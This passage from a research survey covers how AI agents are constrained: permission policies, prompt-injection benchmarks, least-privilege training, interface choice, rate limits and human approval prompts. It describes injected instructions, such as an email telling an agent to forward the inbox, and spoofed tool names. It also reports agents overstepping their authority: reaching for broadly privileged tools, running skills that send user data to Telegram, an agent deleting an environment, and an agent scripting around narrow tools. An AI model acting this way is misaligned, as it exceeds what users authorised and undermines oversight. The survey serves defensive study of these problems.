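In the example, adding the email and Slack tools is an expansion. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name, and this change takes effect at once. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows this, the solver detects that the rule is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

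### Three ways to write the policy

The check depends on good rules, which are hard to write. Researchers have tried rules written by people, by a model and by a fixed procedure. Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work. Its attacks are instructions planted in the data that an agent's tools return. Researchers measure the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes (the task success rate) and the share of attacks that make it do harm (the attack success rate).

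Hand-written policies have done very well in tests. In a comparison reported in *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent and a rival system used them with the same model, and no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, both completed 59% to 60% of the banking tasks and 87% to 89% of the office tasks. But people who write policies for a benchmark can look up its tools and tasks, which they can't do for the new tasks a clerk thinks of every day. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write rules by hand for each step of every possible task.

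They therefore had a model write the policy. In their main experiment, from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote its policies. It wrote the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before reading anything an attacker could have altered. That policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. With updates during the task, the rate fell to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

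The solver contributed little to that 1.0%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison of old and new policies blocked nothing. The result mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote good rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

The researchers also used ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios. Most of the attacks that got past the model's policies there used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers thought people would also struggle to tell them apart unless they already knew which tools to trust. Rules that people wrote with this knowledge stopped every attack.

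Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead rely on a fixed procedure and hide risky tools from the agent until it needs them. People first label each tool with a risk level and, if it is risky, with a fact that some trusted step must establish before the agent can see the tool. In the invoice example, the tool for changing bank accounts could stay hidden until the accounting system records that the clerk has phoned the supplier. A program then looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

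score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The deployer chooses λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk. At the default of λ = 2, a high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the program will choose a much longer sequence of steps to avoid using one.

Iyer and Babu tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon on 80 simulated tasks, with three differently worded attacks on each. They compared their method with an older one that also hides tools the task doesn't need but ignores risk. Under the older method, every model made a high-risk call in exactly 25% of the trials, and under the new one none did. The figures are uniform because 20 of the 80 tasks offered a risky shortcut, which the older method exposed and the new one hid. The experiment therefore confirms that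 an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but provides little evidence about how models behave.

| Who sets the limits | Benchmark | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model, from the request alone (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| A model, with every update approved (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| A model, with a person reviewing (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 0% |
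| A model (Shi and colleagues) | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| People, by hand (Shi and colleagues) | ASB | 70.3% | 0% |
| A fixed procedure with labelled tools (Iyer and Babu) | Their own | 25%, with the older method | 0% |

CaMeL, another design from 2025, sets an agent's steps based on the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't redirect it. Shi and colleagues object that this requires changes inside the agent and affects its usefulness.

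Some newer models start well below the 39.9% attack success rate. Shi and colleagues found that 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with no added defence, and 0.5% with Progent. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10% for the benchmark's standard attacks on the more recent DeepSeek-v4-Pro, also with no added defence. A permission limit prevents fewer additional attacks when the model already resists most of them, at least those on a fixed and well-known list.

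### Attacks that fit inside the task

Permission limits work best when the attacker wants the agent to do something the user's task doesn't require, such as forwarding an inbox when the user asked for a summary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as text that tricks an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. The invoice policy above has the same gap, since it would allow a small draft for goods that never arrived.

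Open-ended requests make this worse. *AutoDojo* generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed list, and it sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to the agent. In banking tasks with no defence, its attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open. A policy would presumably also help less with open-ended requests. Someone writing a policy for "Pay the Harlow invoice for £640" knows almost exactly which call to allow, but "deal with the post" could justify nearly anything.

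A limit also has to hold when the attacker has complete control of the agent. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a design for this case based on seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other programs can reach). The design puts the agent in a closed compartment connected only to the functions its task needs. The researchers run AgentDojo's tasks this way, and also replace the agent with a script that acts as an attacker in full control. Such an attacker can misuse the connected functions but cannot reach any others.

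Iyer and Babu also point out that their method fails if an attacker can forge the evidence that unlocks a risky tool. If the invoice agent could itself record that somebody had phoned the supplier, an email claiming that the call had happened might be enough to unlock the bank-account tool. Only the clerk, or a system that an outsider can't write to, should be able to record the call.

### When the agent errs on its own

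*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep without an attacker, which these attack success rates do not show. The researchers gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had much broader permissions than the others. A question about a calendar might come with one tool that reads only the calendar and another that can open the whole workspace. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, and counted how often an agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

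The rate ranged from below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks but switched to one in another 48 after one or two narrow tools had failed. People also find workarounds when the proper form keeps crashing, but their colleagues may notice.

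*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in a different test, which used skills, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a particular kind of task. In the first part, ten models had to choose the narrowest sufficient skill for each of 600 requests about email, shopping or files. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the requests, mostly by choosing a broader skill than necessary. In the second part, the models received a skill, including its written limits, and had to choose tools for 1,543 requests. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of those.

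These figures probably exaggerate the danger. The benchmark's designers made many broad tools easier to use, with fewer arguments, and didn't tell the models to prefer narrow ones. In the second part, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excess, even a harmless one that only reads data. When the request made the necessary authority fairly plain, the models chose a wrong skill only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time, but when its wording hinted at a wider scope, they failed at least 75% of the time. Li and colleagues also estimate that no model would get through both stages correctly more than 15% of the time, but they multiplied the two success rates rather than having any agent attempt the whole sequence.

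Sometimes the excess comes from the skill itself. Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, led agents to take actions that the user's task didn't authorise or need. To test whether an action was necessary, they ran the task again without it and checked whether the user still got the requested result. One skill was advertised as a way to track and chart periods of concentrated work, but its instructions also had the agent collect details of the user's computer and its command history, and send the report to an outside Telegram account. A manual check of 300 flagged skills suggested that about 94% of such findings were correct.

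A per-task policy would prevent many of these errors. If Yang and colleagues had offered only the narrow tools, no agent could have used a broad one, and the agents could still have completed every task. A policy for the work-tracking skill would not need to allow messages to Telegram. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions for that job had excluded deletion, but somebody would have had to realise beforehand that the job didn't need it.

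But an agent can make many of its own mistakes using only the actions its task requires. If the invoice agent misreads £640 as £460, the program allows the draft, because the agent's task is to enter amounts. Injected instructions are often easier to detect, because they call for actions unrelated to the task. A permission limit can cap the damage from errors like the misread amount, here at £5,000 per draft, but it doesn't make them less frequent. We can therefore infer little from the AgentDojo results about how much a company would lose through ordinary errors with and without a policy.

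### What the limits cost

How many tasks an agent fails because of limits on its permissions depends heavily on how precise those limits are. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with an older defence in which a model removes whole tools before the agent starts. The older defence blocked more of the user's tasks and also let more attacks through, because it couldn't allow a tool for one recipient and forbid it for another. Programs that try to detect planted instructions can make far more tasks fail. In *AutoDojo*, a detector called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but cut the model's task success rate from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

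A badly tuned limit can also block legitimate work. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, their program gave too little weight to risk and planned routes through high-risk shortcuts, which it then did not unlock. Half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. At λ = 1 and above, every task succeeded. At the default setting, the models used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) than under the older method, because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to obtain authorisation.

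Screening skills has similar drawbacks. Wu and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless skills and used about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace would have to screen each version only once. A wrong flag may cost a skill's developer more than the tokens cost the marketplace.

Writing the rules also takes work. Two people labelled the 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test and disagreed about some of them, such as whether a calendar tool that could move a legal deadline was high-risk. They settled these cases by choosing the higher risk level, which is cautious but makes delays more likely. A company with thousands of tools would have much more labelling to do, and would have to redo some of it whenever a tool changed. A model can write policies much faster, but someone may still have to approve updates that expand the agent's permissions. Those made up only 6% of Progent's policy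 updates in the AgentDojo tests.

Benchmarks can also miss what is lost when a policy forbids useful actions that nobody requested. Under the policy above, the invoice agent can email only suppliers. If it notices that the firm has paid Harlow twice, it can't email the finance manager, whereas a clerk would tell the manager in person.

### Can training replace the check?

All of these systems limit an agent from outside the model. A developer might instead train the model to use no more authority than it needs, which would spare everyone the policies. Li and Zhao argue that this can't work. In their view, a harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. An action is different, because the same command to delete an account may be exactly what one user wants and a disaster for another. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority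 the user granted, a safe action must satisfy

auth(a) ⊆ A

Li and Zhao say that A doesn't appear in the text a model reads, so "action safety cannot be installed in weights", the numbers that training adjusts. They conclude that a program that has access to A must check each action.

They have good evidence against one kind of training. In earlier work they cite, models trained to reject planted instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. When a planted message presented deleting a user's account as a quality test, the untrained model refused, but the trained one obeyed such attacks 78% of the time. It had apparently learned to react to suspicious words, and this message contained none.

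Yang and colleagues independently reached a compatible result. They trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's unnecessary use of them fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

Training models directly to avoid unnecessary broad tools works better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of an agent choosing narrow tools and retrying them after faults, then rewarded the models for doing the same. Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the rate for a related model that reasons before it acts fell to 18.9%. The models lost little general ability, with the largest drop being about three points on a test of tool use, in the smallest model.

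Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands in a closed environment. They rewarded it for finishing and penalised it for using more authority than the task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this gain came from the model completing more tasks, since the share of runs that used excess authority fell only from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on a smaller test.

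The restraint didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Tu and Tu's model chose broad tools unnecessarily 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%. An explicit instruction to prefer narrow tools lowered it further, to 26.7%.

These results contradict the strongest form of Li and Zhao's claim, because training clearly can change how much authority a model uses. Their explanation also looks incomplete. In *FORTIS*, which they both co-wrote, the models could read the limits of each skill and often exceeded them anyway, so missing information can't have been the whole problem. GPT-4o needed little more than the user's request to write policies that stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, so the request must have contained much of what A requires.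 Li and Zhao's statement that models held back in under 1.5% of cases is also less well supported. In *FORTIS*, GPT-5.4 took no action in 22.8% of the tool-selection tests, although some of those were unreadable answers.

Written limits inside a skill can also help. Wu and colleagues repaired overreaching skills partly by adding conditions to their instructions and partly by splitting up their scripts. The conditions worked only if the model followed them, which it usually did. After the repairs, agents took 88.6% fewer excessive actions and still completed every task in the test.

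Li and Zhao's practical advice still seems right, because even the best-trained model in Yang and colleagues' study used a broad tool unnecessarily in almost one task in five. A program that checks calls against a list refuses a forbidden call every time, even when someone has fooled the model. But the list itself can be wrong, and a company that has a model write the policy still depends on that model's judgement about what the task needs. Tu and Tu recommend using their training alongside outside checks, because a model that seldom asks for more than it needs leaves the checking program fewer calls to refuse and the supervisor fewer requests to consider.

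## Making agents use human interfaces and work at human speed

A permission policy determines which records the invoice agent may change. It usually doesn't specify whether the agent must click through the clerk's screens or may send requests the clerk never sees, or how fast it may change records. The ability reading of the same-actions rule covers both, so a deployer enforcing it would have to make the agent use the clerk's interface and work at roughly the clerk's pace.

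### Screen, command line and API

An agent that works through the screen receives a screenshot at each step and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. A clerk supervising the agent can follow the pointer through familiar forms and take the mouse at any point. OpenAI offers developers a demo in which an agent fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. A person can watch the browser, take control, hand it back or stop the run.

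On the command line, an agent types commands and reads the text output. A supervisor who knows the commands can check them, interrupt them and run them again, but one who doesn't can tell little more than that the agent is busy.

Through an API, the agent sends a request with named values, such as a supplier and an amount. The clerk sees the request on screen only if a developer has built a display for it. The clerk can't take over halfway through a request, but can stop the agent between requests and finish the job in the accounting program.

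| Route | What the supervisor can watch | How the supervisor takes over | How the supervisor repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | Each click and its visible result | By taking the mouse | With the same clicks |
| Command line | Commands and their text output | By interrupting and typing the next command | By running the commands again, with the right knowledge |
| API | A log of requests, if someone has made it readable | By stopping the agent and opening the ordinary program | Usually with different steps that reach the same result |

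### What it costs to use the screen

Developers also have reasons unrelated to supervision for having agents use graphical interfaces. Many programs lack a complete API, but nearly all have a graphical interface. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues recommend screenshots and simple mouse and keyboard actions because these transfer better between programs.

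Until recently, agents that had to use human interfaces failed most tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, came out in 2024. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that the best agent originally completed under 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of a revised version using only the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%. These scores only partly measure skill with graphical interfaces, because the research group Epoch AI found that an agent can do much of OSWorld with little or no use of them.

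*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes directly by giving the same model the same 729 tasks, such as ordering a laptop or creating an invoice, in three business systems. One agent used a browser, and another used a command line, mainly to send API requests.

| Model | Success: browser / command line | Tool calls per task | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
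|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% / 72.7% | 20.2 / 10.8 | 123 / 53 | $3.29 / $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% / 78.7% | 18.0 / 13.0 | 114 / 77 | $3.97 / $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% / 73.5% | 10.5 / 12.1 | 117 / 96 | $0.43 / $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% / 77.5% | 13.1 / 7.5 | 106 / 54 | $0.69 / $0.09 |

For three of the four models, the two routes were about equally successful, but the browser cost two to six times as much. Gemini did worse in the browser, where it cost almost eight times as much. Most of the extra cost comes from processing a screenshot or a long description of the page at each step. Besides what a person sees, the browser agent could read the page's underlying structure. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three systems, though the costs followed the same pattern on the other two.

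A third agent had only ready-made tools, each for one operation, and completed 33% to 39% of the tasks. On ServiceNow's own system, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something that no tool could do. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the ready-made tools with a single general one that could send any API request, Sonnet's success rate rose from 32.9% to 73.5%, at 15 cents a task. The narrow tools would be the easiest to supervise, but agents limited to them completed far fewer tasks. A more complete set of narrow tools would have done better.

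Other comparisons favour the screen, apparently for the same reason. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, although the screen agent took about 456 seconds per task and the command-line agent 188. But the commands supplied could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the tasks' automatic checker. After the researchers added the missing commands, the command-line agent reached 69.3%. This is an upper bound because they used the checker to choose which commands to add. *MCPWorld* (2025) found a similar gap, with 70.65% success by screen, 53.23% with tools alone and 75.12% with both.

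*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that command-line agents on phones beat screen agents in every category and took about half as many steps, but the 45 tasks were chosen to suit the command line. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations as either buttons or text commands, and the scores differed by at most four points. Their tasks involved navigating simulated buildings and marking objects in images and video, so the result may not carry over to office work.

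Success therefore seems to depend mostly on whether an interface offers the operations a task needs. Sometimes only the screen does. For example, the ServiceNow feature that lets an administrator act as another user relies on data held in the browser. Browser agents managed it 95% of the time, and command-line agents never did. Where both interfaces work, using the screen mainly makes tasks slower and more expensive. At Sonnet's prices, it costs $2,730 more per thousand tasks, which might be worth paying if the screen made the agent much easier to supervise.

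### Easier to follow, or only familiar

The clerk knows what a supplier's page should look like and may notice straight away that the agent has opened the wrong one. But a click reveals little by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains that a click's effect depends on the window's layout, the timing, which field is active and sometimes information the program isn't displaying. An API request to pay Harlow Paper £640 at least includes the supplier's name and the amount.

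The choice of interface affects how easily someone can check an agent's work afterwards. Bechard and colleagues tried to count how often their agents made changes nobody had asked for. For the command-line agent, they could check every request that altered a record. In 465 runs that asked only for information, it tried to change something 9 times. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to read an access code for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the code instead. The researchers couldn't do the same count for the browser agent because its log doesn't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu.

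Approving a click in advance is also awkward. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the program allows a click only inside one particular button. It checks the button's position again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval.

API requests can be misleading too. In ERPNext, one of the business systems in the test, setting a field called "so_required" to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, which is roughly the opposite of what the name suggests. A clerk would probably find the label on the form clearer. But watching the form also has limits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps.

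Even an agent that uses the screen may not work one visible step at a time. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write a script to operate the interface, and one script can loop through many clicks. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) advises developers to shape tools to the model's own abilities, which needn't resemble a clerk's. A deployer who wants the clerk to follow along would have to forbid such scripts or slow them down.

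Restricting an agent to the screen also doesn't narrow what it can do. *What Is the Best Way for AI to Control a Computer?*, an essay by a software developer, describes a screen agent's authority as whatever the user can click. Bechard and colleagues argue that limits should be set on the login, since a single permitted command can reach an entire API. In their tests, even an agent with narrow, ready-made tools got data that none of those tools offered. It did this on 12 tasks by creating a script on the server, which is harder to audit than an ordinary request.

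It is probably best for the invoice agent to create drafts through the API, which costs little to run and leaves a precise log, and for the clerk to review each draft on the usual invoice screen before any money moves. The clerk then decides from a familiar page without having to watch the agent fill it in.

### Every's parity principle

Every, a media and software company, designs its apps by the converse rule, that an agent should have tools for achieving anything a user can do on the app's screens. *Agent-native Architectures*, a guide Shipper wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, calls this rule parity. If a user of a notes app can tag a note as urgent and the agent can't, the agent gets stuck on a request that seems trivial. Under the rule, developers should list every user action next to the way an agent would achieve it, and add whatever is missing. They should restrict the agent's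 access only for a specific reason, such as security. Bechard and colleagues recommend much the same to software companies, whose products would then be easier to automate.

If U is everything the user can do and A is the agent's action set, the two rules are

parity: U ⊆ A

same-actions rule: A ⊆ U

Parity sets a minimum for what an agent can do, and the same-actions rule sets a maximum, so a company can follow both. It would then have to give the agent exactly the actions its user can take (A = U).

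Full parity would work badly for the invoice agent, which could then close suppliers' records but no longer search for duplicate payments overnight. It would also rule out least privilege, because the agent would need every permission the clerk has. Kiro, which had the full permissions of an AWS engineer, came close to satisfying both rules on the day of the outage.

Parity makes more sense as advice about what to build. A developer can provide a tool for every user action, and a deployer can then give each task only the tools it needs. Shipper's exceptions for security leave room for this, though in the guide it is restrictions that need justifying, while under least privilege it is access. The difference is partly due to the products, since Every's examples are reading and note-taking apps, where a mistake might lose someone an afternoon's notes.

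The guide also recommends "no silent actions", meaning that an agent's changes should appear immediately in the user's view. The same-actions rule doesn't require this, but a supervisor would benefit from it under either rule.

### Speed as part of an action

Parity and the same-actions rule both compare kinds of action, and neither formula mentions how often the agent may take them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to review each one:

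200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

An hour of the agent's work therefore takes a person 100 minutes to review. A supervisor who did nothing else could review 120 actions an hour, and one who could spare 15 minutes of each hour could review 30. Reviewing a random tenth of the 200 actions would take only 10 minutes, but nobody would check the other 180.

Real agents are faster than this. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, Sonnet made about 730 tool calls an hour on the command line and about 590 in the browser. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each call would need almost five hours to review one hour of the browser agent's calls. Making an agent use a human interface therefore does little to make it slow enough for a person to check.

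Many of those calls only read information, so a supervisor might skip them. Across the four models, the command-line agent sent 3.3 requests per task that would change something, and the systems refused 31% of these. At an average of 70 seconds per task, that leaves roughly 117 changes an hour. Reviewing only these would still take one person about 59 minutes of every hour for a single agent.

Three kinds of limit can bring the number down. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in a given time. In one common design, the agent has a store of credits, each action uses one, and new credits arrive at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the store holds B credits and r arrive per hour, the agent can take at most

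B + r × T

actions in T hours. With 10 credits and 30 more each hour, the invoice agent could enter ten invoices in a burst but no more than 40 in its first hour. Any further request waits, fails or goes to the clerk.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend in a given period, and a batch limit restricts how many records one request can affect. An agent may need both as well as a rate limit. A limit of 30 requests an hour gives little protection if one request can pay 500 invoices, and a spending cap does not prevent deletions. If the clerk checks the agent every two hours, and the agent can make 30 payments an hour of up to £5,000 each, it could send £300,000 to a fraudster between checks. A cap of £10,000 a day would reduce the possible loss to £10,000, even if nobody checked until evening.

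The accounting system or the bank has to count the payments, because a single exchange with the model can contain a script that sends a thousand requests. OpenAI's sample programs stop after 6 or 20 exchanges, which keeps an agent from running indefinitely but doesn't limit how many payments it makes. The count also has to cover all of a company's agents, because otherwise ten agents could together make ten times as many payments as the limit allows.

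Strict limits also slow useful work. With a cap of 30 changes an hour, 3,000 corrections would take 100 hours, and some automation is useful only because it is faster than people. Limits on payments and deletions usually slow agents less than a general speed limit does, since agents spend much of their time reading. Reading sensitive data may need its own limit, though, because an agent can copy a whole table in seconds.

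### AlphaStar's cap on actions

DeepMind tested what a human-like speed limit does to a strong system when it built AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players command dozens of units in real time, and good players take several actions a second. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to nil each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than they did, but it could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. Many players also objected that the average hid short bursts of very fast and precise control. Komincz then beat a version that had to use the camera, although that version had trained for only seven days. DeepMind judged from internal tests that it was almost as strong as the original.

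DeepMind required the final version of AlphaStar to use the camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that it still ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. AlphaStar was considerably weaker when trained with a much tighter cap. It was also weaker with a looser one, perhaps because it then focused on quick manoeuvres over strategy during training.

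A cap near human speed thus left AlphaStar stronger than nearly everyone it played. The five-second window is worth copying, because a limit per minute would have allowed the bursts that players complained about. But DeepMind chose the cap to make the contest fair, and a person still could not have supervised the program's play. Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, and reviewing one minute of play at 30 seconds per action would take over two hours. People play at such speeds without anyone approving their moves, so an agent limited to human speed can still act far too fast for a person to check.

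### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 through orders it was entitled to place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the causes in an October 2013 order. Knight's trading program, which used no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

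Before that morning, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. This function was meant to send small orders until the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the function no longer stopped when it should. When the market opened, the eighth server began buying and selling without that limit.

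The program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. A trader at Knight could have made any one of these trades by hand, but reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would have taken that trader more than 33,000 hours.

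People did have chances to intervene. Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. During trading, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

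The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block clearly mistaken orders, and orders above set financial limits, before they reach the market. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen and raised no automatic alarms. The firm paid a $12 million penalty.

Slowing the program to human speed would have prevented the loss, but it would also have closed the business, because Knight handled far more orders than people could send by hand. A dollar limit would have disrupted the business much less. Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At the average pace of that morning, the program would have reached that limit in less than a second.

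## Having people approve what an agent does

The hope behind the same-actions rule is that people will recognise a bad action if they could have taken it themselves. They may well do so, but only if they look at what the agent is doing. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop orders that its traders could have placed themselves.

### Four chances to look

The most familiar check is the approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse an action before it runs. When the model returns a tool call, the harness checks it against a list of calls that need no permission. If the call isn't on the list, the harness pauses and shows it to the supervisor, who can allow it, refuse it or allow all similar calls from then on. The clerk supervising the invoice agent might see eighty prompts like "Create draft for Harlow Paper, £640?" in one morning.

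The clerk could instead approve a plan before the agent starts, watch it work, or review the results afterwards.

| Check | What the supervisor judges | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | One action, just before it runs | The supervisor approves out of habit |
| Plan approval | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent departs from the plan |
| Live watching | Each action as it happens | The agent is too fast, or the supervisor looks away |
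| Review afterwards | The finished work | The work looks right, or the harm is already done |

People seldom watch agents live, even when they know the work well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it ran. They split the work into small pieces, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the code at the end. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code, and one developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. After every correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had altered something else.

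Many of them took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code that passed its tests was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what their author thought of. One developer did read and approve every line when the code had to fit into a larger system.

Another shortcut is to switch approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is close to allowing anything, since a Python program can, for example, delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off altogether. Running the agent in a sandbox removes the need for many prompts, though not for actions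 that have to reach other computers.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment on people who still got approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

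The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces the supervisor with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

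| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where a second opinion would have been most useful. The 5% figure rests on six refusals.

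Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers would have understood the command if they had seen it on its own. Some may have been in the position of Lee, the journalist who kept approving commands without knowing what they did. But the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Nobody forgets what a shell command does in the course of an afternoon, so the drop looks like fading attention. (The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate it.)

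There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers' own projects were not at risk, and an engineer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers had no real product deadline, and people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The gap is also very wide. If engineers refused such commands three times as often on their own projects, they would still refuse only about 41% of them.

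A bigger omission is that the experiment didn't measure false alarms, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls made by Anthropic's own employees, so that version wasn't getting its results by refusing everything.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Willison, a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

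### Approval in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, though people often read it that way. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. The figure is worrying because people in the experiment approved most of the requests they should have refused.

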